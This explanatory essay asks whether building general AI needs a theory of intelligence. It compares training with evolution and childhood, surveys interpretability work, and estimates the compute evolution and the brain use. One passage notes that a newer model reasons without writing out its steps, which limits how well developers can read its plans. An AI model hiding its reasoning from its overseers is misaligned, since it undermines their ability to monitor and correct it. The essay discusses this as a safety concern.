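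The same rule works for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters because of a method called backpropagation. This method works backwards through the network from the error and finds the rate of change for every parameter, with about twice the work of making the prediction. Changing each parameter slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network after each change would take 175 billion runs.

Gradient descent usually trains one network rather than a population, and it calculates which way to change the network before changing it. Natural selection has no equivalent of this calculation and depends on random mutations. In a network with *d* parameters, a small random change typically alters the loss by only about 1/√*d* as much as an equally large change along the gradient, and half the time it makes the loss worse. For GPT-3, 1/√*d* is about one in 420,000.

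Gradient descent and natural selection can both get stuck at local optima. Erden writes that developers give networks far more parameters than they should need in theory, because the extra freedom helps training escape them. Gradient descent also needs a loss that changes smoothly as the parameters change, whereas natural selection doesn't need an animal's survival to change smoothly with its genes.

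Some researchers look for a more literal kind of selection inside the network, in which circuits (groups of units that do one job together) compete to survive training. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started out with this view but came to doubt it, because its predictions depend heavily on how circuits and their environments are defined. Biologists have less trouble with such definitions, since they can usually tell where one animal ends and the next begins.

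### How much does each trial teach?

In pre-training, the text supplies the correct answer for every word the model predicts. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates how much of this information a model could retain. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves room for about 0.07 bits per token. The total is still roughly 130 gigabytes, more than a hundred times the capacity of the human genome, though neither figure measures how much of the space holds useful information.

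Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pre-training, gets much less information from each attempt. The model tries to solve a problem, and a program or another model grades the result. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade. It then has to learn about all of those steps from that one grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit. This is much closer to natural selection, where the feedback on an animal's whole life is its number of descendants.

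Sutskever thinks it would help to use a "value function", an estimate, partway through a task, of how well things are going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, without waiting for the end of the game. Sutskever expects value functions to make training faster, but he thinks anything they can do is also possible without them.

Another way to learn more from each trial is to make better guesses. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), combines selection with a language model already trained on a lot of code. The user supplies a starting program and a way to score candidates automatically. AlphaEvolve shows the language model some of the best programs so far, and the model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs the new versions, scores them, keeps the promising ones and repeats.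 One search found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

Novikov and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. The results got worse when the system stopped building on earlier successes and when it used only a smaller language model, so selection and knowledge both contributed. This fits the idea of Castle and his co-authors that knowledge and trials can substitute for each other. It doesn't answer Deutsch's objection that nobody can write an automatic test for a good new explanation, because AlphaEvolve needs a score that is easy to compute, such as a count of multiplications.

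### Does training resemble evolution or childhood?

If training plays the role that evolution played for humans, developers may not need to understand minds, since evolution produced them without any understanding. But if training is more like a childhood, somebody first has to provide what a baby gets from its genes, including the ability to learn.

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers the comparison with childhood. In his version, programmers take the place of evolution, and the code they write corresponds to the genome. Training corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model corresponds to an adult's way of thinking. He accepts that automatic searches will tune some settings of the learning algorithm, but doubts that a search will design the whole algorithm while its programmers have no idea how it works.

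One of his reasons is that automatic search suits programs that are complicated but take little compute to run. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs has to allow for countless shapes and colors, and it can run thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer, and they rest on fairly simple principles, for example that something seen once will probably turn up again.

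A search with slow trials also gets little information from them. Byrnes thinks an early general AI would need at least weeks or months to learn about the world from scratch. If each trial takes a month, a ten-year search has time for 120 rounds. Keeping the better of two candidates in each round gives 120 bits of information, or 15 bytes. Keeping the best of a thousand gives about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. That might be enough to adjust an algorithm people have already designed, but it's very little for inventing one.

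A network that trains on text can get round this by learning how to learn as a by-product, without anyone restarting it from scratch for each trial. Byrnes grants that GPT-3 does something like this, since its early layers compute things that its later layers use. But he didn't think it would be enough for general AI, because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at once and couldn't keep expanding its knowledge without more training.

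Karpathy describes an experiment in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line, then a new *x*, and trained it to predict the matching *y*. They found something that resembled gradient descent inside the trained network. A straight line is very simple to learn, but the experiment does show that an automatic search can find, as a by-product, a learning procedure that nobody programmed.

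Karpathy is wary of both comparisons. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, so evolution must have built in a great deal. Developers don't know how to copy that process, so they train models to imitate internet text instead. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model some initial knowledge and ability. Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, because DNA has far too little room to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that during pre-training a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures for solving problems. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

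Sutskever told Patel that he doesn't think pre-training has a human analog, though it is meant to stand in for both evolution and childhood. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but seems to understand what they know more deeply. Evolution may also have given people things that are hard to get from text. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever guesses that emotions act as a built-in value function.

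The choice of comparison affects what people expect to happen next. Human abilities grew rapidly in a brief period of evolutionary time, and some writers expect AI to make a similar leap when something inside the model starts learning faster than training can teach it. Quintin Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Genes couldn't carry what an animal had learned to its offspring, so most of that learning was lost until culture provided another way to pass it on. Gradient descent doesn't have this limitation, because each update starts from everything the network has learned so far.

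Byrnes, Karpathy and Sutskever agree that developers aren't simply rerunning evolution. Developers supply the learning algorithm, and people wrote most of the training text. The success of language models is therefore good evidence that engineers don't need a theory of the finished mind, but weak evidence that evolution's method would work by itself.

In Byrnes's comparison, engineers still have to understand the learning algorithm. He says that people have "directly invented, understood, and programmed" every such algorithm. They certainly understand each step of the arithmetic, but it is much less clear whether they understand why those steps produce a system that can reason. An understanding of why is closer to what Deutsch means by a theory.

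### A proof that learning can't work

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that no search of this kind will produce human-like intelligence. They imagine an engineer who has error-free examples of how people behave in various situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program of limited length that is at least slightly better than random guessing at responding as a person might.

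They claim that even this is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively as the situations get more complicated. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Consider a different problem. You get samples from an unknown source, with a promise that either some short program fits them perfectly or no short program beats guessing. You have to say which is true.
2. Complexity theorists have shown that this problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems called NP. Most of them believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of these, though nobody has proved it.
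3. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for her task. You could run it on your samples and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat guessing, you would know that a perfect program existed.
4. You would then have a fast method for the problem in step 1. Since there almost certainly isn't one, the engineer doesn't have a fast method either.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Step 3 works only if the engineer's method works on the samples from step 1, which can come from many kinds of artificial sources. But the engineer only needs a method that works on human behavior, which may have patterns that make it much easier to learn.

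Problems that are hard in general often have easy cases. Deciding whether a long logical formula can be true is a standard example of a hard problem, but engineers who check chip designs routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. They can do this because formulas from real chips have a lot of structure.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Its defenders would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the relevant behavior lacks such helpful structure. They would also have to account for each learning system's bias toward some patterns over others, which might suit human behavior well.

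His objection defeats the proof as it stands, but doesn't show that human behavior is easy to learn. Only building the systems can show that. A proof about how difficulty grows would also leave open how long any particular task takes. Evolution is an awkward case for van Rooij and her colleagues too, because it produced human cognition without understanding anything. They could reply that evolution had an enormous amount of time and never had to imitate a creature that already existed.

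### Do developers understand what the search has found?

Developers have no agreed theory of intelligence, yet their models proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures in 2026. General AI may need such a theory, but these abilities didn't. Developers might still get one by studying the models, much as Carnot studied steam engines that already worked. Interpretability researchers are trying to do this by looking inside trained networks, with mixed results so far.

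One of their tools diagrams the internal steps that lead from a prompt to a model's answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that these diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that even then they covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In late 2025, its interpretability team still introduced the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the page where it publishes its work, with the remark that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally.

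The team has since changed its priorities, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main goal used to be to understand a network's mechanisms fully, which it hoped to do by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving practical problems.

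Researchers can also think they understand a network when they don't. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed related to the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers have the same problem. Several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which haven't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

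Other researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on individual neurons, the units of an artificial network. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, concluded from such cases that networks pack unrelated ideas together arbitrarily. He now blames weak tools and the design of the early models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one such model, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

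A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports him, reporting that neurons in language models are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Cammarata co-wrote that study, so it is not independent confirmation, and he calls his own view a working hypothesis. If he and his colleagues are right, researchers will be able to say what most of a model's parts do. That would be real progress, but researchers would still have to explain why the parts together can prove a theorem. Similarly, biologists could describe many of the brain's cells long before anyone had a good account of thought.

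The lack of understanding may matter more for safety as models improve. Developers can now learn something about a model's plans by reading its written reasoning. Lindsey reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This is the strongest current support for the moderate claim that engineers might build general AI without a theory of intelligence but couldn't rely on the AI they built.

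Erden adds that people can't easily take a trained network apart, replace one component or connect it to a program they already trust, as they can with most machines. He compares machine learning to the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century account of evolution that combined natural selection with genetics. He thinks the synthesis needed a better explanation of how bodies develop, and that AI similarly needs systems whose internal structure people can follow.

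### What can the theory-first view still claim?

Deutsch has said a model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how and why it did so, a hypothetical Altman put to him in September 2025. Altman specified that the result "still just looked like a language model output", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, so Deutsch wasn't asking for a different kind of machine.

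He cares about the explanation as much as the physics. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't meet this condition, because people had posed those problems long before.

Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is fair if general AI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Deutsch has a different idea of general intelligence. He thinks anything able to create new explanations could in principle do so on any subject.

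A more serious difficulty is that a model trained on scientists' letters and memoirs could make up a convincing story about why it chose a problem. Researchers would probably have to look inside the model to check whether the story was true, so Deutsch's test might be hard to apply without better interpretability.

Someone who thinks engineers need a theory can also argue that evolution produced human intelligence and language models copied it by learning to imitate text people wrote. On this view, training shows that engineers can copy intelligence without understanding it, but copying might stop working where there is nothing left to copy. This explains well why training worked so quickly. But reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers even if no one has written them down before, and the proofs of 2026 were new. Engineers who want general AI also have no reason to avoid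 copying human intelligence.

In November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". People learn mathematics and programming well, although neither existed for most of human evolution, so he infers that people have a better way of learning and not just useful instincts. He thinks this points to a principle that machine learning still lacks, and he didn't expect a hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything without new ideas.

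That would support Deutsch if the missing idea had to come from a theory of how people think, but it might come from somewhere else. Sutskever describes the research of 2012 to 2020 as trying one thing after another and noticing when something interesting happened. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, came out of that period, and no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 chips. If the next important idea arrives the same way, engineers will have needed an insight about learning but may still be unable to explain the mind it produces.

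## How much computation did evolution use, and what does that figure bound?

If engineers had to repeat evolution inside a computer to build general AI, the upper limit on the computation needed would depend on how much computation evolution did. People estimate that amount by multiplying a few rough quantities, and small differences in what they count can change the answer a thousandfold.

### Counting neurons

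Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals. In a genetic algorithm, testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation, and testing a candidate brain plausibly means simulating it while it develops, learns and behaves.

Most of the neurons belong to insects. A honeybee has just under a million, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while many smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, Shulman and Bostrom assume that each of the 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. People hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

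A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP for each second of activity. A billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. The total is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 1,000 FLOP per second × 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds = 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

To get through all this in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life did, at 10³⁷ FLOP per second. More detailed models of the neuron would raise that rate, and cruder ones would lower it:

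| Model | FLOP per second for each neuron | FLOP per second to rerun evolution in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Neuron with realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The top of that range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. It would be correct only if each neuron needed just one operation every 1,000 seconds.

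The corrected figure, 10³⁴ FLOP per second, also fits their argument better. They say that even a century of progress at the pace they estimated, a tenfold increase in computing power every 6.7 years, wouldn't close the gap. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote did 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. A century at that pace would multiply this by about 10¹⁵, just reaching 10³¹, whereas reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years.

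### Cotra's evolution anchor

The figure people usually cite is lower. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from general AI, though Cotra expected it to need roughly the abilities of a human brain. One of her reference points, the evolution anchor, adds up the computation that all nervous systems have done since the first animals with neurons.

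She dates those animals to about 600 million years ago, when animals split from other complex life, and rounds the time since then to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the animals themselves she uses nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive at once run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she takes 10²¹. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so she allows each worm 10,000 FLOP per second. This gives

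10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Later summaries don't always use the same inputs. For example, Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) uses 10²⁰ animals at 10⁵ FLOP per second each, which gives the same product, 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than Shulman and Bostrom's. It is based on 10²¹ *C. elegans* worms with 302 neurons each, or about 3 × 10²³ neurons, each doing about 33 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as much computation per neuron, and a process that runs about three times as long.

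Neither team can be confident about the computation per neuron. Published estimates for the human brain run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and Cotra uses 10¹⁵. If her figure for worms could be wrong by the same factors, the evolution anchor could be anywhere from 10³⁸ to nearly 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

### Do the worms discredit the estimate?

On Cotra's figures, a human brain does as much computation as 100 billion nematodes, but there are more than 100 billion nematodes for every person. The seven billion people in her calculation therefore do slightly less computation than the nematodes, at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second against 10²⁵. The human population has also been this large only very recently. A constant population of ten million people with brains like ours would have done about 10³⁵ FLOP over 300,000 years, or a millionth of the evolution anchor.

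This looks like a problem for the method. The nematodes alive today aren't our ancestors, and most of their computation seems to have little to do with human intelligence.

Cotra reasons that because animals with large brains evolved late, the average ancestor over the whole period was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode does. That is plausible for a single animal, but the population she uses, 10²¹, is that of an entire phylum, far more than any one ancestral species is likely to have had. Her estimate therefore includes many animals from lineages that did not lead to humans.

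Removing the worms from the count wouldn't change the total much, because insects would still contribute a comparable amount. If insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total, as Shulman and Bostrom assume, they do about three times as much computation as Cotra's nematodes at the same rate per neuron. If the average insect has only 3,000 neurons, they do about a tenth as much. Insects aren't our ancestors either, so the same objection applies to any attempt to count all animals.

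If the figure is used as an upper limit, it still holds when irrelevant animals are counted, though it is higher than necessary. Alexander defends the figure only on these grounds, and doubts that Australia's marsupials were strictly necessary for human intelligence. The objection is more serious if the figure is used to estimate how much computation AI will need, because the figure mostly reflects how common small animals are.

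### What would bring the figure down?

Engineers could use smaller populations as well as aim selection at intelligence. Cotra points out that animal populations depended in size on how many animals their habitats could support, and were probably much larger than an efficient search would need. But smaller populations would lower Hledík and colleagues' limit on how fast selection can add information to a genome.

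Engineers could also use shorter and more reliable tests. A clever animal can die in a drought while a duller one survives, so survival is a noisy measure of how good a brain is. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test might need far less computation than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. If an animal lives for 30 days and a 30-second test is enough, the test reduces the computation by a factor of 86,400. But a test that short couldn't measure what the animal learns over a week.

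Skipping the evolution of cell chemistry also saves a lot of work, but both totals start with nervous systems, so they already exclude that work.

Shulman and Bostrom's range of possible savings, from a factor of 10⁵ to 10²⁵, would cut their total of 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP to between 3 × 10³⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹. The lower figure is less than twice what OpenAI used in 2018 to train GPT-1, its first GPT language model, according to New York Times figures cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Hardly anyone thinks general AI was that close in 2018, so the largest savings are hard to believe if the result has to be human-level intelligence.

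Existing AI systems are better evidence that evolution's total is wasteful. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Cotra estimates that animals performed a hundred times as much computation in a single second. If capability depended on computation alone, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and similar to jellyfish. However, the comparison favors AlphaStar because it began by learning from recordings of human games, an advantage evolution lacked.

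### What would push it up?

Both totals leave out the cost of simulating the world the animals lived in, although a worm's neurons fire in response to what it touches and smells. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection to Cotra's estimate. It appears with several others in a draft review on the Effective Altruism Forum by Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They list how much each objection would change the original 10⁴¹ FLOP:

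| Objection or alternative | Effect |
|---|---|
| Simulate an environment as well | Adds 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the total stays at 10⁴¹ |
| Simulate life and its surroundings molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| Start from the energy the Earth receives | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Allow for the chance that Earth was lucky | Multiplies the total by up to a million |
| Add simulated bodies and a wider range of brain designs | Higher, with no figure |
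| Allow for better methods than natural selection | Lower, with no figure |

The small figure for the environment is misleading because its lower end is based on running one world of the video game Minecraft, which couldn't hold 10²¹ worms. Ahuja and Schmidt get that lower end by taking a home computer that can run the game, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and running it for a billion years. For the upper end, they use a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere, running for the same length of time.

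If engineers used as much computation on the simulated world as on the brains, the total would only double. The world would get 10²⁵ FLOP per second, enough for one Minecraft computer for every 25 square meters of the Earth's surface, which covers 5 × 10¹⁴ square meters. But if each worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The total depends on how detailed a world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that would do and made little progress.

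The estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP comes from a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. It assumes one FLOP per second for every atom in 10 billion people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings, and then multiplies by 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this rate per atom is almost certainly too low and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. Intelligence also seems unlikely to depend on the position of every atom in a forest.

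Another researcher, Ege Erdil, avoids counting animals by starting from sunlight. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of it a year. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, and at a temperature near absolute zero, a year of sunlight is enough for about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil then divides by roughly 10¹¹ because the Earth is warmer than that, one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems use far more energy than the minimum, and most sunlight doesn't power anything that computes. This leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ in a billion years.

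Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain, which they expect to be better than that of nature as a whole. This gives upper limits of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹. These limits look too low. A brain that uses about 20 watts and does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, and a billion years of sunlight at that rate comes to 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10⁴⁰ would require assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computation. The result therefore depends mainly on the share of sunlight counted, and it gives little additional reason to trust Cotra's estimate.

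If human intelligence was partly luck, a rerun of evolution might have to go on much longer than the original. Erdil puts the increase at a factor of a million at most, even on Hanson's estimate that civilizations that spread through space arise on only about one planet in 10²⁰. The factor can be far smaller than 10²⁰ because extending one run raises the chance of success more than adding separate runs does. In the hard-steps model, if six steps are needed, running for twice as long makes success 64 times as likely. Erdil also argues that no increase is necessary if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last 10 million years, because so short a period is unlikely to contain a hard step.

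Cotra knew her estimate left out other computation, such as that in the cells that came before true neurons. In the simplest animals, simulating the DNA might even take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She also expected engineers to improve on natural selection in several ways, which would reduce the computation needed. She kept the estimate at 10⁴¹ and treated the omissions and improvements as offsetting each other, which she describes as "an easy fudge".

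### How far away are today's training runs?

The largest known training runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Parekh cites New York Times figures that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just under that. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates the compute used for other leading models from the hardware. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, drawing 300 megawatts, can do 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so three months at 40 percent of full speed comes to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *model size scaling in 2023 2031* starts from the same figure for 2026 and forecasts 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

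By Cotra's figures, animals performed 10²⁷ FLOP every 100 seconds. Matching the evolution anchor would take 100 trillion training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each, and matching Shulman and Bostrom's total would take 300 quadrillion.

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another 20 years at that rate would multiply it by about 10¹⁴, enough to reach Cotra's figure. But growth can't continue that long without enormous gains in energy efficiency. At the efficiency of those H100 chips, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 45,000 years.

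Engineers would have to cut the computation needed to rerun evolution by a factor of five trillion to fit it into a training run of the size projected for 2028. The savings that Shulman and Bostrom consider possible range from far less than this to far more.

### What kind of limit is it?

The evolution anchor gives a cost ceiling, and only under certain conditions:

- The count has to include everything that mattered, including as much of the environment as intelligence needs in order to evolve.
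- Evolution on Earth can't have been very lucky, or the figure has to be large enough to cover the failed attempts.
- The engineers' search has to achieve at least as much with each FLOP as natural selection did.

If all of these hold, general AI need not take more than about 10⁴¹ FLOP. It could take far less, because engineers may find a more efficient method than evolution.

Cotra uses the figure in much this way. She put the chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the evolution anchor at about 10 percent. She thought 25 percent was defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would justify 50. When she combined the evolution anchor with her other reference points to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, she gave it a weight of only 10 percent. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn would reduce this weight to 3 percent, because evolutionary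 algorithms are inefficient compared with the methods developers use now.

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need to try something similar on modern computers. The historical evidence applies directly only to the first, because only a faithful rerun of evolution is known to work, and a faithful rerun would have to include the environment. Each shortcut brings the computation closer to what people could run, but relies on a judgment that intelligence would still evolve without the omitted part. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ already includes one such shortcut, since it leaves out the environment.

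No training run that people can afford in the near future could test this ceiling of 10⁴¹ FLOP. The ceiling would be consistent with a run of 10²⁸ FLOP producing general AI, and also with a run of 10³⁰ FLOP failing to produce it.

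## Does the brain show the least that intelligence can cost to run and to teach?

It is easier to test whether the brain sets a floor on the resources intelligence needs than whether it sets a ceiling, because existing machines already do some of a person's mental work. The answer may differ for running a mind and for teaching one, since a mind that takes few resources to run could still take many to teach.

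### How much computation does a brain do?

Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP directly. One way to estimate them is to take a part of the brain whose job programmers can imitate, and scale up. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. By his account, it looks for edges and movement in about a million patches of the image, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each patch, so matching the retina would take

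10⁶ patches × 10 times per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's computation gives an estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain. Moravec had estimated 10¹³ in 1988, also from the retina.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that the retina does much more than this, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. It is also unclear how to scale up from the retina to the brain, which is a thousand to a million times as large, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, connections or energy use. Estimates that start from the retina therefore range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

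The other common method is to count signals between neurons. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. But 200 times per second is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire, and Carlsmith thinks the average is between 0.1 and 1 times per second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. If Kurzweil had assumed one signal per second per connection, he would have got 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec.

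The rest of the spread comes mostly from how much detail people think matters. Grace (2015) cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for emulating a brain as a network of individually firing neurons. Carlsmith mentions a very detailed neuron model that could imply 10²¹.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to do everything a brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary below 10 percent. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer. So even a perfect estimate of the brain's computation wouldn't show the least computation needed to do what the brain does.

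### Could a machine manage with fewer operations?

Yudkowsky is confident that intelligence could run on less computation than the brain uses. One of his arguments in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is about speed. A neuron spiking 200 times a second can take only about 100 steps in half a second, so anything the brain does in that time must use huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. A chip can take a billion sequential steps in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its operations in turn, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

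Suppose a machine has to find a name in an alphabetical list of a million. A serial machine can check the middle name, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step needs a million parts that each check a different name. A machine with time for two steps still needs about 2,000 comparisons.

Yudkowsky also argues that transistors are exact while neurons are noisy. A chip can add 16,986 and 11,398 in one operation. A person takes several seconds, and in that time a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs several quadrillion operations.

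These arguments make it very likely that some mental work needs fewer operations than the brain spends on it, but they don't show how much of general intelligence is like that. For example, detecting edges all over a picture takes about the same number of operations whether a machine does them one at a time or all at once. Someone who thinks for an hour also has time for many steps in a row, so the argument from speed applies best to quick judgments.

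Language models provide a rough check on whether intelligence can run on less computation than the brain uses. A model does about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and a word takes up to two tokens, so a model that uses a trillion parameters does about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per word. People talk at about 200 words a minute, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in the time it takes to say one word, or 75 times as many as the model. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP per second, the two are about equal. The comparison favors the model, because the speaker is also seeing, hearing and keeping her balance. A model can also lose this advantage entirely if it generates thousands of words of reasoning before a short answer.

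By Carlsmith's estimate, a human brain performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP in its first 30 years. The largest AI training runs of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is between 10 and 100,000 times as much.

### How close is the brain to the physical limit on energy?

The brain runs on about 20 watts. To judge how good that is, people often compare it with the Landauer limit, the least energy that it takes to erase one bit. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics don't let that difference simply vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

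E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, as *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates.

A brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If it does 10¹⁵ operations per second and each erases one bit, it uses about 7 million times the minimum energy. Current digital circuits erase hundreds of bits in each multiplication, and if the brain's operations did the same, it would use only about 10,000 times the minimum. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million lies between these. He points out that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane before it can fire again quickly.

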